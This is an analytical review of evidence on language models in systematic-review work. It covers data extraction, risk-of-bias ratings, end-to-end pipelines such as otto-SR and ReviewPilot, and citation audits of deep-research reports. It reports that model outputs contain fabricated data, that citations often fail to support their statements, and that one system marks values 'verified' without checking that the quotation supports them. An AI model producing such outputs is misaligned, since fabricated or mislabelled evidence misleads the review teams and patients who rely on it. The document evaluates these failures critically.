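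*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested two language models on papers from five scientific fields. The models did moderately well on single properties, such as the country or sample size, but almost never produced a complete record linking the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size. If each of five values in a record were right 70% of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, about 17% of records would still be right (0.7⁵). A result near zero therefore suggests that the models had trouble linking the values as well as finding them. Their errors included swapping cause and outcome, mixing values from separate analyses and merging several results into one. Giving the models many papers at once made these errors worse.

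Their papers report correlations and regression results, often many in a single table. A randomized trial with two named groups is probably easier, especially if the form has a separate column for each value. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that fills in 133 columns for each trial in advanced prostate cancer. A single pass through the paper scored 89% against clinicians' values, and an agent that searched the document scored 92%. Claude Opus 5 did the scoring, with half credit for partly correct or incomplete answers. The agent also gave a page and quotation for every value, which makes a wrong link much easier for a person to find.

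### Models as second extractors

Two people normally extract the data, so a model could replace just one of them. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (2025), Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested this on 30 articles from three reviews. On July 5, 2024, they asked Elicit and GPT-4o three questions about each article. The table shows how many of the 30 answers were complete and correct.

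| Question | Elicit | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study design | 30 | 29 |
| Population characteristics | 28 | 26 |
| Variable for the review's main outcome | 22 | 21 |

These counts amount to 89% for Elicit and 84% for GPT-4o. The published sensitivities are slightly higher, at 92% and 89%, because Helms Andersen and colleagues accepted answers with one missing data point, reasoning that the human extractor would already have that value. Both tools got the same question about the same article wrong in only four of 90 cases, all involving data from tables.

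As in screening, a second reviewer helps mainly when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. The test could not measure whether a person and a model make different mistakes, because it used the agreed human data as the reference standard. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) scores both against a consensus, using 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin disease. Elicit was right on 81.4% of them and the human reviewers on 86.7%. Whenever the two agreed, their answer was scored as correct, which would allow a team to check only the disagreements. But this result is guaranteed if the people who set the consensus accepted agreed answers without rechecking the papers.

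Agreement between two models is harder to interpret. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, two models agreed with each other 87% of the time on whether a paper extended an existing disease model, but matched the human answer only 78% and 80% of the time. The human answers may have been wrong, or the models may have misread the papers in the same way, as repeated GPT-5.4 runs did when screening the gaze records. Repeated runs can also make different mistakes. When Gartlehner and colleagues reran the Claude 2 test four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but all but one of the errors were in different items.

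### AI assistance in six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) compared two workflows inside six reviews that were still in progress. This design, called a "study within reviews", can show whether a tool helps a working team, which tests on finished reviews do not show. In one workflow, one person extracted the data and another checked them, while in the other, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. Both teams worked on the same 63 studies, which yielded 9,341 items. Adjudicators who did not know which team had used Claude compared the results and consulted the papers wherever the teams differed.

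The error types and times below come from later slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025).

| Measure | Claude and a human checker | Two people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
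| Median minutes per study | 84 | 125 |

This is good evidence that a model can take over the first extraction when a person checks the result, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy alone. The final error rate of 9% depends on how many items Claude got wrong, how many of those errors the checker corrected, and how many new errors the checker introduced. If the checker introduced none, Claude could have been wrong on 18% of items with half of those errors corrected, or on 10% with only a tenth corrected. The checker contributes far more in the first case, and only a model-only arm could distinguish the two. The checkers did miss some serious errors, since 0.8% of the items, or about 75, still contained fabricated data.

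The human-only workflow also falls short of the independent double extraction that Cochrane requires for outcome data. Cochrane's CESAR study drops tools with a sensitivity below 92%, and neither workflow reached that level, although CESAR may count errors differently. The adjudicators reopened the papers only when the two teams disagreed, so they could have missed identical mistakes.

The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence interval suggests. The interval for the AI-assisted workflow, 90.4% to 91.6%, matches a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent. But items from the same paper are not independent, because they share its difficulties and the same extractor. Preliminary results from two of the reviews had an interval of 86.1% to 92.0%, more than twice as wide as the same calculation would give for their 2,228 items. In those two reviews,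 the topic made more difference than the workflow. Error rates were 5.5% with Claude and 6.5% without it in the review of mental health programs for children, and 13.6% and 15.4% in the review of care for bereaved people.

The time saved also varied. For studies of nerve blocks after chest surgery, the median time was 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The journal version says only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative. This more cautious claim fits the data better.

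A smaller experiment, reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, supports the same conclusion. Two medical researchers extracted data with and without suggestions from LEADS, a model specialized in medical literature. With the suggestions, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% and their average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds.

The versions of Claude in the six reviews (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol from June 2026, describes a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. The researchers also plan to test whether the model can find and correct its own errors, which would help show whether it needs a human checker.

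### How one wrong number changes a pooled result

In the Claude 2 test on psoriasis trials, the model's output revealed 21 minor errors in the human reference data. One person had recorded the standard deviation of illness duration as 1.1 instead of the paper's 11.1. Illness duration would not have entered a meta-analysis, but the same error in an outcome can change the conclusion.

Suppose four trials measure pain on a 100-point scale. Each has 50 patients per group and a standard deviation of 11.1 in both groups. Compared with placebo, the drug changes pain by −8 points in the first trial and by 0, −1 and +1 in the others. The standard error of each difference is

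SE = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂) = √(11.1²/50 + 11.1²/50) = 2.22

With inverse-variance weights (1/SE²), each trial gets a quarter of the total weight. If an extractor enters 1.1 for one group of the first trial, that trial's standard error falls to 1.58 and its 1/SE² weight doubles.

| Data entered for the first trial | Its share of the weight | Pooled difference (95% CI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 25% | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
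| One standard deviation entered as 1.1 | 40% | −3.2 (−5.1 to −1.2) |
| Both standard deviations entered as 1.1 | 97% | −7.8 (−8.2 to −7.3) |
| Result left out | 0% | 0.0 (−2.5 to 2.5) |

One misplaced digit turns an inconclusive result into a statistically significant benefit, even though the extractor copied every mean correctly. With both standard deviations wrong, the first trial almost entirely determines the result. Mistaking standard errors for standard deviations causes an error of roughly this size, since the standard error of each group's mean here is 11.1/√50, or 1.6. A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between trials, would weight the trials more equally and so reduce the error's effect.

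Omitting the result changes the estimate more than the single wrong standard deviation does, and omission is the most common error in both Li's test and the six live reviews. A simple software check could flag a standard deviation ten times smaller than the others, but it could find a missing result only if it also had a record that the trial had measured pain.

### Risk-of-bias ratings

*Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* compares risk-of-bias ratings from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024, with those in 12 Cochrane reviews of drug treatments. Accuracy was highest for random sequence generation, at 87.3%, and lowest for selective reporting, at 41.8%.

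Trial reports often state in one sentence how they generated the random sequence. Reviewers judge selective reporting by comparing the published outcomes with the trial's protocol or registration, which a model cannot do from the article alone. These domains belong to Cochrane's older tool, which has three ratings (low, high and unclear), so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Human raters also agree more about the random sequence than about most other domains. Some of the model's apparent errors may be cases where a second person would also have disagreed with the Cochrane reviewers.

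As with screening, accuracy can look high simply because most items have the same answer, so even 87.3% may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose Cochrane reviewers rate 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as high risk. A model that also rates 10 trials as high risk, but gets only two of them right, is 84% accurate. A model that rates every trial as low risk is 90% accurate, even though it finds none of the high-risk trials.

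| Model | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | High-risk trials found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rates 10 trials as high risk | 84% | 0.11 | 0.80 | 2 of 10 |
| Rates every trial as low risk | 90% | 0 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 |

For the first model, chance agreement is 82% under kappa. Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement but estimates it as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "low" ratings. This gives only 18%, so the corrected agreement stays high. AC1 avoids kappa's very low values, but here it gives the higher score to the model that found no high-risk trials.

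A review team that relied on either of these models would treat at least eight of the ten high-risk trials as sound, and could overrate the certainty of the evidence. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of model and human ratings for each domain, or at least the share of high-risk trials that the model identified.

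## Tests that follow a review through several stages

In a real review, each stage starts from the previous stage's output, including its mistakes. Single-stage tests such as the one by Sanghera and colleagues cannot measure the effect of those mistakes, because the researchers give the model a clean set of records every time. Three recent projects, otto-SR, SciLitBench and ReviewPilot, cover both screening and extraction, but they mostly score each stage separately. None of the three measures the quality of the search, though MetaSyn does (see "Experiments on which studies are left out").

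### otto-SR

otto-SR is a set of language models that screens articles, extracts data and rates risk of bias. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested it in four phases. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, names the models as GPT-4.1 for screening, o3-mini-high for extraction and Gemini 2.0 Flash for converting PDFs to text, all of which are now old. A person uploads the search results, so otto-SR's work begins after the search.

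| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records, 5 reviews | Original authors' decisions after full-text screening | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Extraction | 4,495 values from 495 studies, 7 reviews | Original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies, 12 reviews | Original ratings after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | No human arm |
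| Rerun of Cochrane reviews | 146,276 records, 12 reviews | Two people reviewed every discrepancy | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies in the original reviews |

The human arm consisted of graduate-level researchers. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao calls their method a traditional dual workflow, which normally means that two people make each decision and settle their conflicts. Their sensitivity of 81.7% is low for pairs, which found 97.5% of the eligible studies in the randomized trial of abstract screening described earlier. The researchers in the otto-SR test were applying another team's criteria and were scored against that team's decisions, so they lost points whenever they read a vague criterion differently. otto-SR also had to apply the other team's criteria and still missed far fewer studies. It therefore outperformed these researchers, but not necessarily the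 original teams.

At a specificity of 97.9%, otto-SR wrongly kept up to 680 of the 32,357 records, compared with about 615 for the human reviewers. Some of these records may have been eligible studies that the original authors had overlooked.

The reference standard for extraction is fairer to a model because adjudication can correct mistakes in the published data. Still, human accuracy was 79.7%, about nine points lower than in the six live reviews where one person extracted and another checked. Inexperience or a stricter definition of an error could explain the difference. In *meta-pipe*, a paper on their own review software, Lin and Yeh (2026) also caution that the otto-SR evaluation used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

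For risk of bias, otto-SR's agreement with the adjudicated ratings, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale (used for observational studies) and 0.74 for QUADAS-2 (used for studies of diagnostic tests). AC2 is a relative of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Like AC1, it stays high when most studies have the same rating. For example, if the reference standard rates 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as "some concerns", the middle rating, a tool that rates all 100 as low risk has a kappa of 0 but an AC2 of 0.97. This assumes that a rating one step off earns three-quarters of the credit. The 0.98 for RoB 2 could therefore reflect excellent ratings or a set of trials that hardly differed in their risk of bias.

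### The rerun of 12 Cochrane reviews

In the last phase, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the primary analyses in one issue of Cochrane reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25). Across 12 reviews, that upper quartile implies that nine had no wrong exclusions and three had at least one.

otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, 78% more than the 64 in the original reviews. Not all of the additional studies are necessarily oversights, because an update also picks up studies that appeared after the original search. The first version of the abstract, which the project page reproduces, gives a median of two studies per review that the authors had likely missed. That is plausible, since Ford's team found 22 missed trials in eight reviews of irritable bowel treatments.

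With the new data, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. A change in significance shows little about how much a result changed, because a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04 counts the same as one that moves from 0.6 to 0.001. Two people had verified the screening and extraction outputs before these calculations, so the changes do not show what otto-SR would have produced without human checking. The first version of the paper described the system as working "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", but the current version uses neither phrase.

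The first version also reported that otto-SR did in two days what would traditionally take about 12 work-years. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the 12-year figure assumes one year of work per review. Lin and Yeh cite an average of about 1,100 person-hours for a traditional review. At 2,000 hours a year, 12 reviews would then take about 6.6 work-years. Two days is still far less, but it appears to exclude the time people spent verifying the outputs.

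Outside researchers have had little chance to repeat any of this. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page by a librarian who asked the developers for access, reports that they had not released the tool publicly as of 2026. Cochrane's advisers gave Otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with the RAISE guidance, one point below the highest score awarded, according to slides published by the National Academies. Cochrane chose two other tools for its CESAR study.

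### SciLitBench

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, September 2026) followed a single review from search results to extracted data. Zabaleta and Lin used their own review of computational methods for automating literature reviews, for which the search returned 42,981 records. They tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because researchers can preserve these models and repeat the test later.

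For abstract screening, the researchers labeled 2,000 records by hand and tested the models on 1,800 of them. Prompts that spelled out both inclusion and exclusion criteria raised the average F2 by 28.8% over a generic question. Combining votes from several model configurations also helped. The most cautious rule kept a record if at least three of five strong configurations, or at least four of ten others, voted to keep it. This rule found every eligible record, with a precision of 0.275.

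The published recall figures imply that the test set held 47 eligible records, so people would have had to read about 171 records to find them. Finding all 47 shows only that sensitivity is probably above 94%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because Zabaleta and Lin chose the arrangement for its perfect score on those same records.

The rest of the collection provides a better test. The models kept 4,165 of the remaining 40,981 records, and people confirmed 1,767 of those as eligible. Zabaleta and Lin then checked a random 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two eligible ones. At that miss rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low, the models would still have missed about 147 studies across all the rejected records, giving a sensitivity of roughly 92%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 77% to 99%, because the sample contained only two misses.

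When most papers are eligible, a model can score highly on full-text screening even if it rejects few of the ineligible ones. Llama 3.3 70B found all 172 eligible papers in a labeled set of 200, with a precision of 0.91 and an F2 of 0.98, but keeping all 200 would have given an F2 of 0.97. When Zabaleta and Lin applied the model to another 812 papers, it rejected 27 and kept 57 that people then excluded, so it caught at most a third of the ineligible papers.

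The extraction test covered 888 papers and six fields. For fields that can have several labels, Zabaleta and Lin used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the human annotation, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct labels are A and B and the model answers A and C, the overlap is 1/3. For the two open-ended fields, an LLM judge decided whether the model's statements matched the annotated evidence. Zabaleta and Lin adjusted the judge's scores using a sample of 100 papers with human labels.

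| Field | Measure | Best open-weight model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Scientific domain | Overlap | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Review stage automated | Overlap | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Computational approach | Overlap | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Evaluation results | Share of evidence recovered | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Limitations | Share of evidence recovered | 0.25 | 0.25 |

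The scores in the third column come from more than one model. On the open-ended fields, mainly the models that wrote very little had high precision. On evaluation results, for example, Llama 3 70B had the highest precision, 0.92, but recovered only 1% of the evidence. A reader who checked only what that model wrote would find few errors and might not suspect how much was missing.

Some low scores reflect the test setup as much as the models. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss got the publication year right for 97% of papers, while the 120-billion-parameter version was right for only 80%. Zabaleta and Lin had limited the larger model to 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) to fit it on their hardware, which probably cut off parts of long papers.

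They also ran three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, on the first four fields for all 888 papers. Their results tables list only the open-weight models, so the published scores do not show whether the commercial models would extract the approach any better.

### ReviewPilot

ReviewPilot, released in October 2026, divides a review among several agents. Researchers set the criteria in conversation with the system, which then gives a reason for each screening decision and a quotation for each extracted value. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the system with an earlier one, AgentSLR, and with a single plain prompt. They used data from infectious disease reviews by a group at Imperial College London. The screening test had 5,614 records on Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika. Experts had kept 854 of these after reading the titles and abstracts.

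ReviewPilot had the highest macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for included and excluded records, with all three language models. Xue and colleagues do not report sensitivity for the included records alone, and they caution that their averages cannot show whether ReviewPilot misses fewer of them. Sensitivity can, however, be calculated from the other figures. If R is the average of sensitivity and specificity, K the share of records kept and p the share that experts included, then

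sensitivity = K + (1 − p)(2R − 1)

| Model | Method | Macro F1 | Records kept | Sensitivity (calculated) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-6-luna | Plain prompt | 0.70 | 35% | 91% |
| gpt-6-luna | AgentSLR | 0.71 | 33% | 90% |
| gpt-6-luna | ReviewPilot | 0.77 | 27% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Plain prompt | 0.63 | 45% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | AgentSLR | 0.72 | 33% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.78 | 26% | 87% |
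| GLM-5.3-Flash | Plain prompt | 0.57 | 54% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | AgentSLR | 0.65 | 42% | 96% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ReviewPilot | 0.76 | 29% | 91% |

With every model, ReviewPilot missed more of the papers that the experts had kept than any other method did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it missed about 77 of the 854, compared with 22 for the plain prompt. Its F1 was higher because it sent far fewer irrelevant records to full-text screening. Missing more papers to achieve this may be acceptable for a quick overview, but it is a poor choice for a systematic review. Some of the missed papers might have failed full-text screening anyway. But Xue and colleagues refined ReviewPilot using scores on the same records, so it may do worse on new ones.

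The extraction test used 178 papers that experts had already included, so it did not carry over any screening errors. Across five fields, ReviewPilot's F1 was between 0.78 and 0.79. With gpt-6-luna, F1 was 0.92 for whether the authors had shared their code, but only 0.57 for which of 17 kinds of intervention a disease model covered. Of the answers that could be checked, about 71% were entirely correct and had a supporting quotation that the system had found in the paper, compared with 41% to 45% for AgentSLR. ReviewPilot labels a value "verified" once it finds the quotation in the text, even if the quotation does not support the value.

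Xue and colleagues also compared ReviewPilot with two annotators from their own team on sets of 90 or fewer new records. In biomedicine, its kappa was 0.91 with each annotator, slightly above the 0.86 between the annotators. In human-computer interaction, its kappa was 0.79 with one annotator and 0.67 with the other, compared with 0.73 between the annotators.

### How errors compound

If errors at each step of a review are independent, the chance that a study is handled correctly throughout is the product of the accuracy rates at each step. Lin and Yeh calculate that ten steps with 95% accuracy each would leave about 60% of the results correct (0.95¹⁰). They consider this too pessimistic for meta-pipe, a ten-stage pipeline they have described but not yet validated. They argue that people check the work at five points, that the statistical software adds no language-model errors, and that wrongly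 rejecting a study does not corrupt the data from other studies. The last argument is weaker than the other two, because omitting one large trial can change a pooled result considerably.

Obtaining full texts, a step that most tests skip, can lose more studies than screening does. In ReviewPilot's demonstration review of biomedical papers, the system could not obtain the full text of 336 of the 1,705 papers it kept, or 20%. In the review on human-computer interaction, it failed for 153 of 980, or 16%. SciLitBench has full texts for 1,012 of its 1,819 eligible abstracts. A pipeline that kept 89% of eligible papers and obtained 80% of those would pass on 71% for extraction. Reviewers can request the missing papers through a library if the system lists them, as ReviewPilot does.

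Errors also add up across the fields extracted from a single paper. Zabaleta and Lin ran Llama 3.3 70B through all the review stages on 1,000 papers. Abstract screening kept 97.6% of the relevant papers, and 33 papers reached extraction. The model extracted every field correctly for only 4 of those 33 (12%, 95% confidence interval about 5% to 27%).

Moderate accuracy on each field can produce a result this low. By the same multiplication, 70% accuracy on each of six fields leaves about 12% of papers fully correct (0.7⁶) if the mistakes are independent. The true share can range from zero, if the mistakes are spread across as many papers as possible, to 70%, if they all fall in the same difficult papers.

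Llama's actual scores were uneven. Multiplying its scores on the first four fields gives 7%, which is within the uncertainty of the cascade result. Including the two open-ended fields lowers the product to 0.4%, far below that result. Either the mistakes clustered heavily or the cascade used an easier standard for the open-ended fields, perhaps by leaving them out.

### Why otto-SR and SciLitBench disagree

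The two projects had similar screening results. otto-SR found 96.7% of eligible studies, and the SciLitBench models found perhaps 92%. For extraction, however, Cao and colleagues report that otto-SR extracted 93.1% of values correctly, while Zabaleta and Lin report that the SciLitBench models extracted data correctly from 12% of papers.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring rule. The otto-SR test had about nine values per study. If errors were unrelated, an accuracy of 93.1% per value would make about 52% of the studies correct on all nine. The human arm, at 79.7%, would get 13% of the studies fully correct, about the same as Llama in the SciLitBench cascade. Blinded adjudicators can also accept a defensible answer that differs from the original one, whereas Jaccard overlap counts any label outside the annotators' list as an error.

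Accuracy also depends on the type of field. Publication year has one correct answer, which a paper normally prints. Labeling a paper's computational approach means applying categories that the researchers devised, and extracting limitations requires judgment about what counts as one and how finely to divide them. otto-SR's test used data from published reviews, whose authors usually define the items they need in advance. ReviewPilot's lower scores on interventions suggest that newer models still have difficulty with fields that require judgment.

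Differences between the models probably explain some of the remaining gap in results. Cao and colleagues used commercial models from 2025, one of them designed for step-by-step reasoning. Many of the 22 open-weight models were older or much smaller, and some could not read a whole paper. Testing the three commercial models on SciLitBench's fields would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

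SciLitBench also has no human comparison for extraction. Zabaleta and Lin relabeled samples of their screening decisions and agreed with themselves almost perfectly, but they did not have a second person independently extract the evaluation results or limitations. Two careful readers might list quite different limitations for the same paper. A model that recovers 25% of one annotated list has therefore missed most of that list, but we don't know how much more another person would recover. otto-SR does include a human comparison, but it lacks SciLitBench's public data and repeatable models. Running otto-SR and a few trained reviewers on the same SciLitBench papers would show how much of the disagreement comes from model error rather than ordinary differences between readers.

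## Audits of citations in machine-written reports

People who use a deep research agent usually receive only the finished report, so they can check its citations but not how the agent screened sources or extracted data. Several teams have checked thousands of citations at a time, mostly with an LLM judge, and found that the cited sources usually exist but often do not support the statements attached to them.

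### How an audit works

An auditor splits the report into statements, matches each statement with the sources it cites, and fetches those sources, usually as web pages. A person or an LLM judge then decides whether each source supports its statement. Many audits allow only two verdicts, pass or fail. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses three labels (supported, contradicted and insufficiently evidenced), so it can distinguish a report that gets a trial's result backward from one that cites a page where the result does not appear.

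The rule for matching citations to sentences can change the score by itself. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences. The first states that relapse is common after depression, the second gives a trial's relapse rate, and the third gives the same trial's dropout rate. The only citation is to the trial and follows the third sentence. The trial supports the second and third sentences but not the first.

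In their tests of OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues measured citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall, the share of statements needing support that have it from their own citations. A three-sentence paragraph might cite a trial only in its last sentence, although the trial supports the last two. Its precision would be 100% but its recall only 33%, because the first two sentences have no citation of their own. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also accepts sources cited a few sentences away, which would raise the share of supported sentences to 67%. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so it would count the first sentence as a misuse of the trial, although a reader might see that the citation belongs only to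 the other two.

### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller's team, at the consulting firm PwC, published its comparison of 14 models in May 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote cited answers to research questions. The team used software to test whether each link worked. It used an LLM to assess whether the linked page was on the same topic as the statement citing it and, separately, whether the page supported the statement's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows eight of the models.

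| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

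For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the statement is correct. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 11 points below GPT-5.2.

The fact check is strict. A citation fails if the page contradicts the statement or lacks the fact, or if the judge is uncertain, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the statement is false. The judge also scores each source separately. If a sentence cites one trial for the relapse rate and another for side effects, both citations can fail because neither trial supports the whole sentence.

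Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance check, but they do not say whether the judge saw full pages for the fact check. If the same limit applied, statements drawn from the results section of a long journal article would usually fail, because the judge would see little beyond the abstract and introduction.

The judge itself is another source of error. Onweller and colleagues do not name the model, and they calibrated it by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments without publishing how often people agreed with it. They do cite an earlier benchmark of such judgments, on which a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored only about 80%. Suppose their judge correctly accepts 80% of supported statements and correctly rejects 80% of unsupported ones. If p is the true share of supported statements, the observed pass rate is

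observed = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = (observed − 0.2) / 0.6

Under this assumption, the true rate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 95% instead of 77%, but GPT-5.4 would stay at about 46%. Random mistakes by the judge could therefore explain most of the best model's failures, but not the low scores of the models in the middle. A judge that mainly rejected good citations, for instance because it saw only part of the page, could lower every model's score.

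The sample is also probably smaller than the 130 research questions Onweller and colleagues describe. The published shares of questions that produced a cited report (such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%) are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30 questions.

### The effect of more searches

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, two of the models could make for each report.

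| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average decline from 2 to 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the decline. Its score fell sharply between 2 and 10 calls and again between 100 and 150, but hardly changed in between. The scores at 2 calls may rest on very few citations, because an agent that makes two calls finds few pages to cite. Onweller and colleagues give no counts, but 11 of 14 citations would produce the 78.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%.

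Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more material is more likely to cite the wrong source for a fact. Asai's team found something similar in 2024 when they raised the number of passages from 5 to 25. The citation score of the small Llama 3.1 8B dropped to as low as 10 out of 100, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed near 40. The decline may also occur because longer searches lead to more detailed reports, with more numbers for the judge to reject. Onweller and colleagues did not hold the statements constant, so their test cannot separate the two explanations.

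Systematic reviews depend on extensive searching. An agent limited to two searches would cite more accurately than one that ran more, but it would miss most of the eligible studies.

### Where the errors arise

A deep research system passes information through several agents, any of which can introduce an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors back through three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received.

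In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report, and 84.7% of the report's errors arose there. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not fully support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the orchestrator had relied on a note with no source. Many failed citations may therefore be attached to statements that are accurate but hard to trace.

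Agents that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, another of the three systems, they had an error rate of 0.9%, even with the small GPT-5 nano. In AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of the sampled sentences. The systems differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the overload explanation. It also suggests that systems should extract findings from each study separately before combining them, as human reviewers do.

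Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than Onweller's team did. On 50 sentences, the judge matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between two people was 0.71. They then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and replaced the intermediate notes with excerpts from the sources. Citation recall rose by 5%, so most of the problem remained.

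### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for medicine. SourceCheckup, its automated audit of seven models, covered 800 common medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who independently assessed the material reached similar conclusions.

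The figures for whole answers look worse because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If 30% of statements failed independently, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported. Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so either its answers were very short or its failures clustered in some of them. The 30% figure is the right one to compare with human quotation error rates, because researchers also count those errors by statement.

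SourceCheckup tested models that are now old. Its result for GPT-4o is close to Onweller's later figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed on 31% of citations, but the two audits used different questions and judges.

### OpenScholar and the claim of parity

Asai and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that OpenScholar's citation accuracy matches that of human experts. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. OpenScholar retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticizes and revises the draft, and then adds citations where a statement lacks support.

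Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers written by experts, rating them on organization, coverage, relevance and usefulness, but not on citation accuracy. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts'. When the researchers shortened the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of the experts', they won or tied on 75% of the 50 questions tested. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have focused on the overall writing instead of checking facts and citations.

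A language model scored the citations separately, using the F1 score of citation precision and recall. On the same set of questions, OpenScholar scored 37.5 out of 100 with GPT-4o, 42.8 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 54.7 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Of the two versions that experts rated, they preferred the GPT-4o version more often, although its citation score was lower. The main results table gives no citation score for the experts' own answers.

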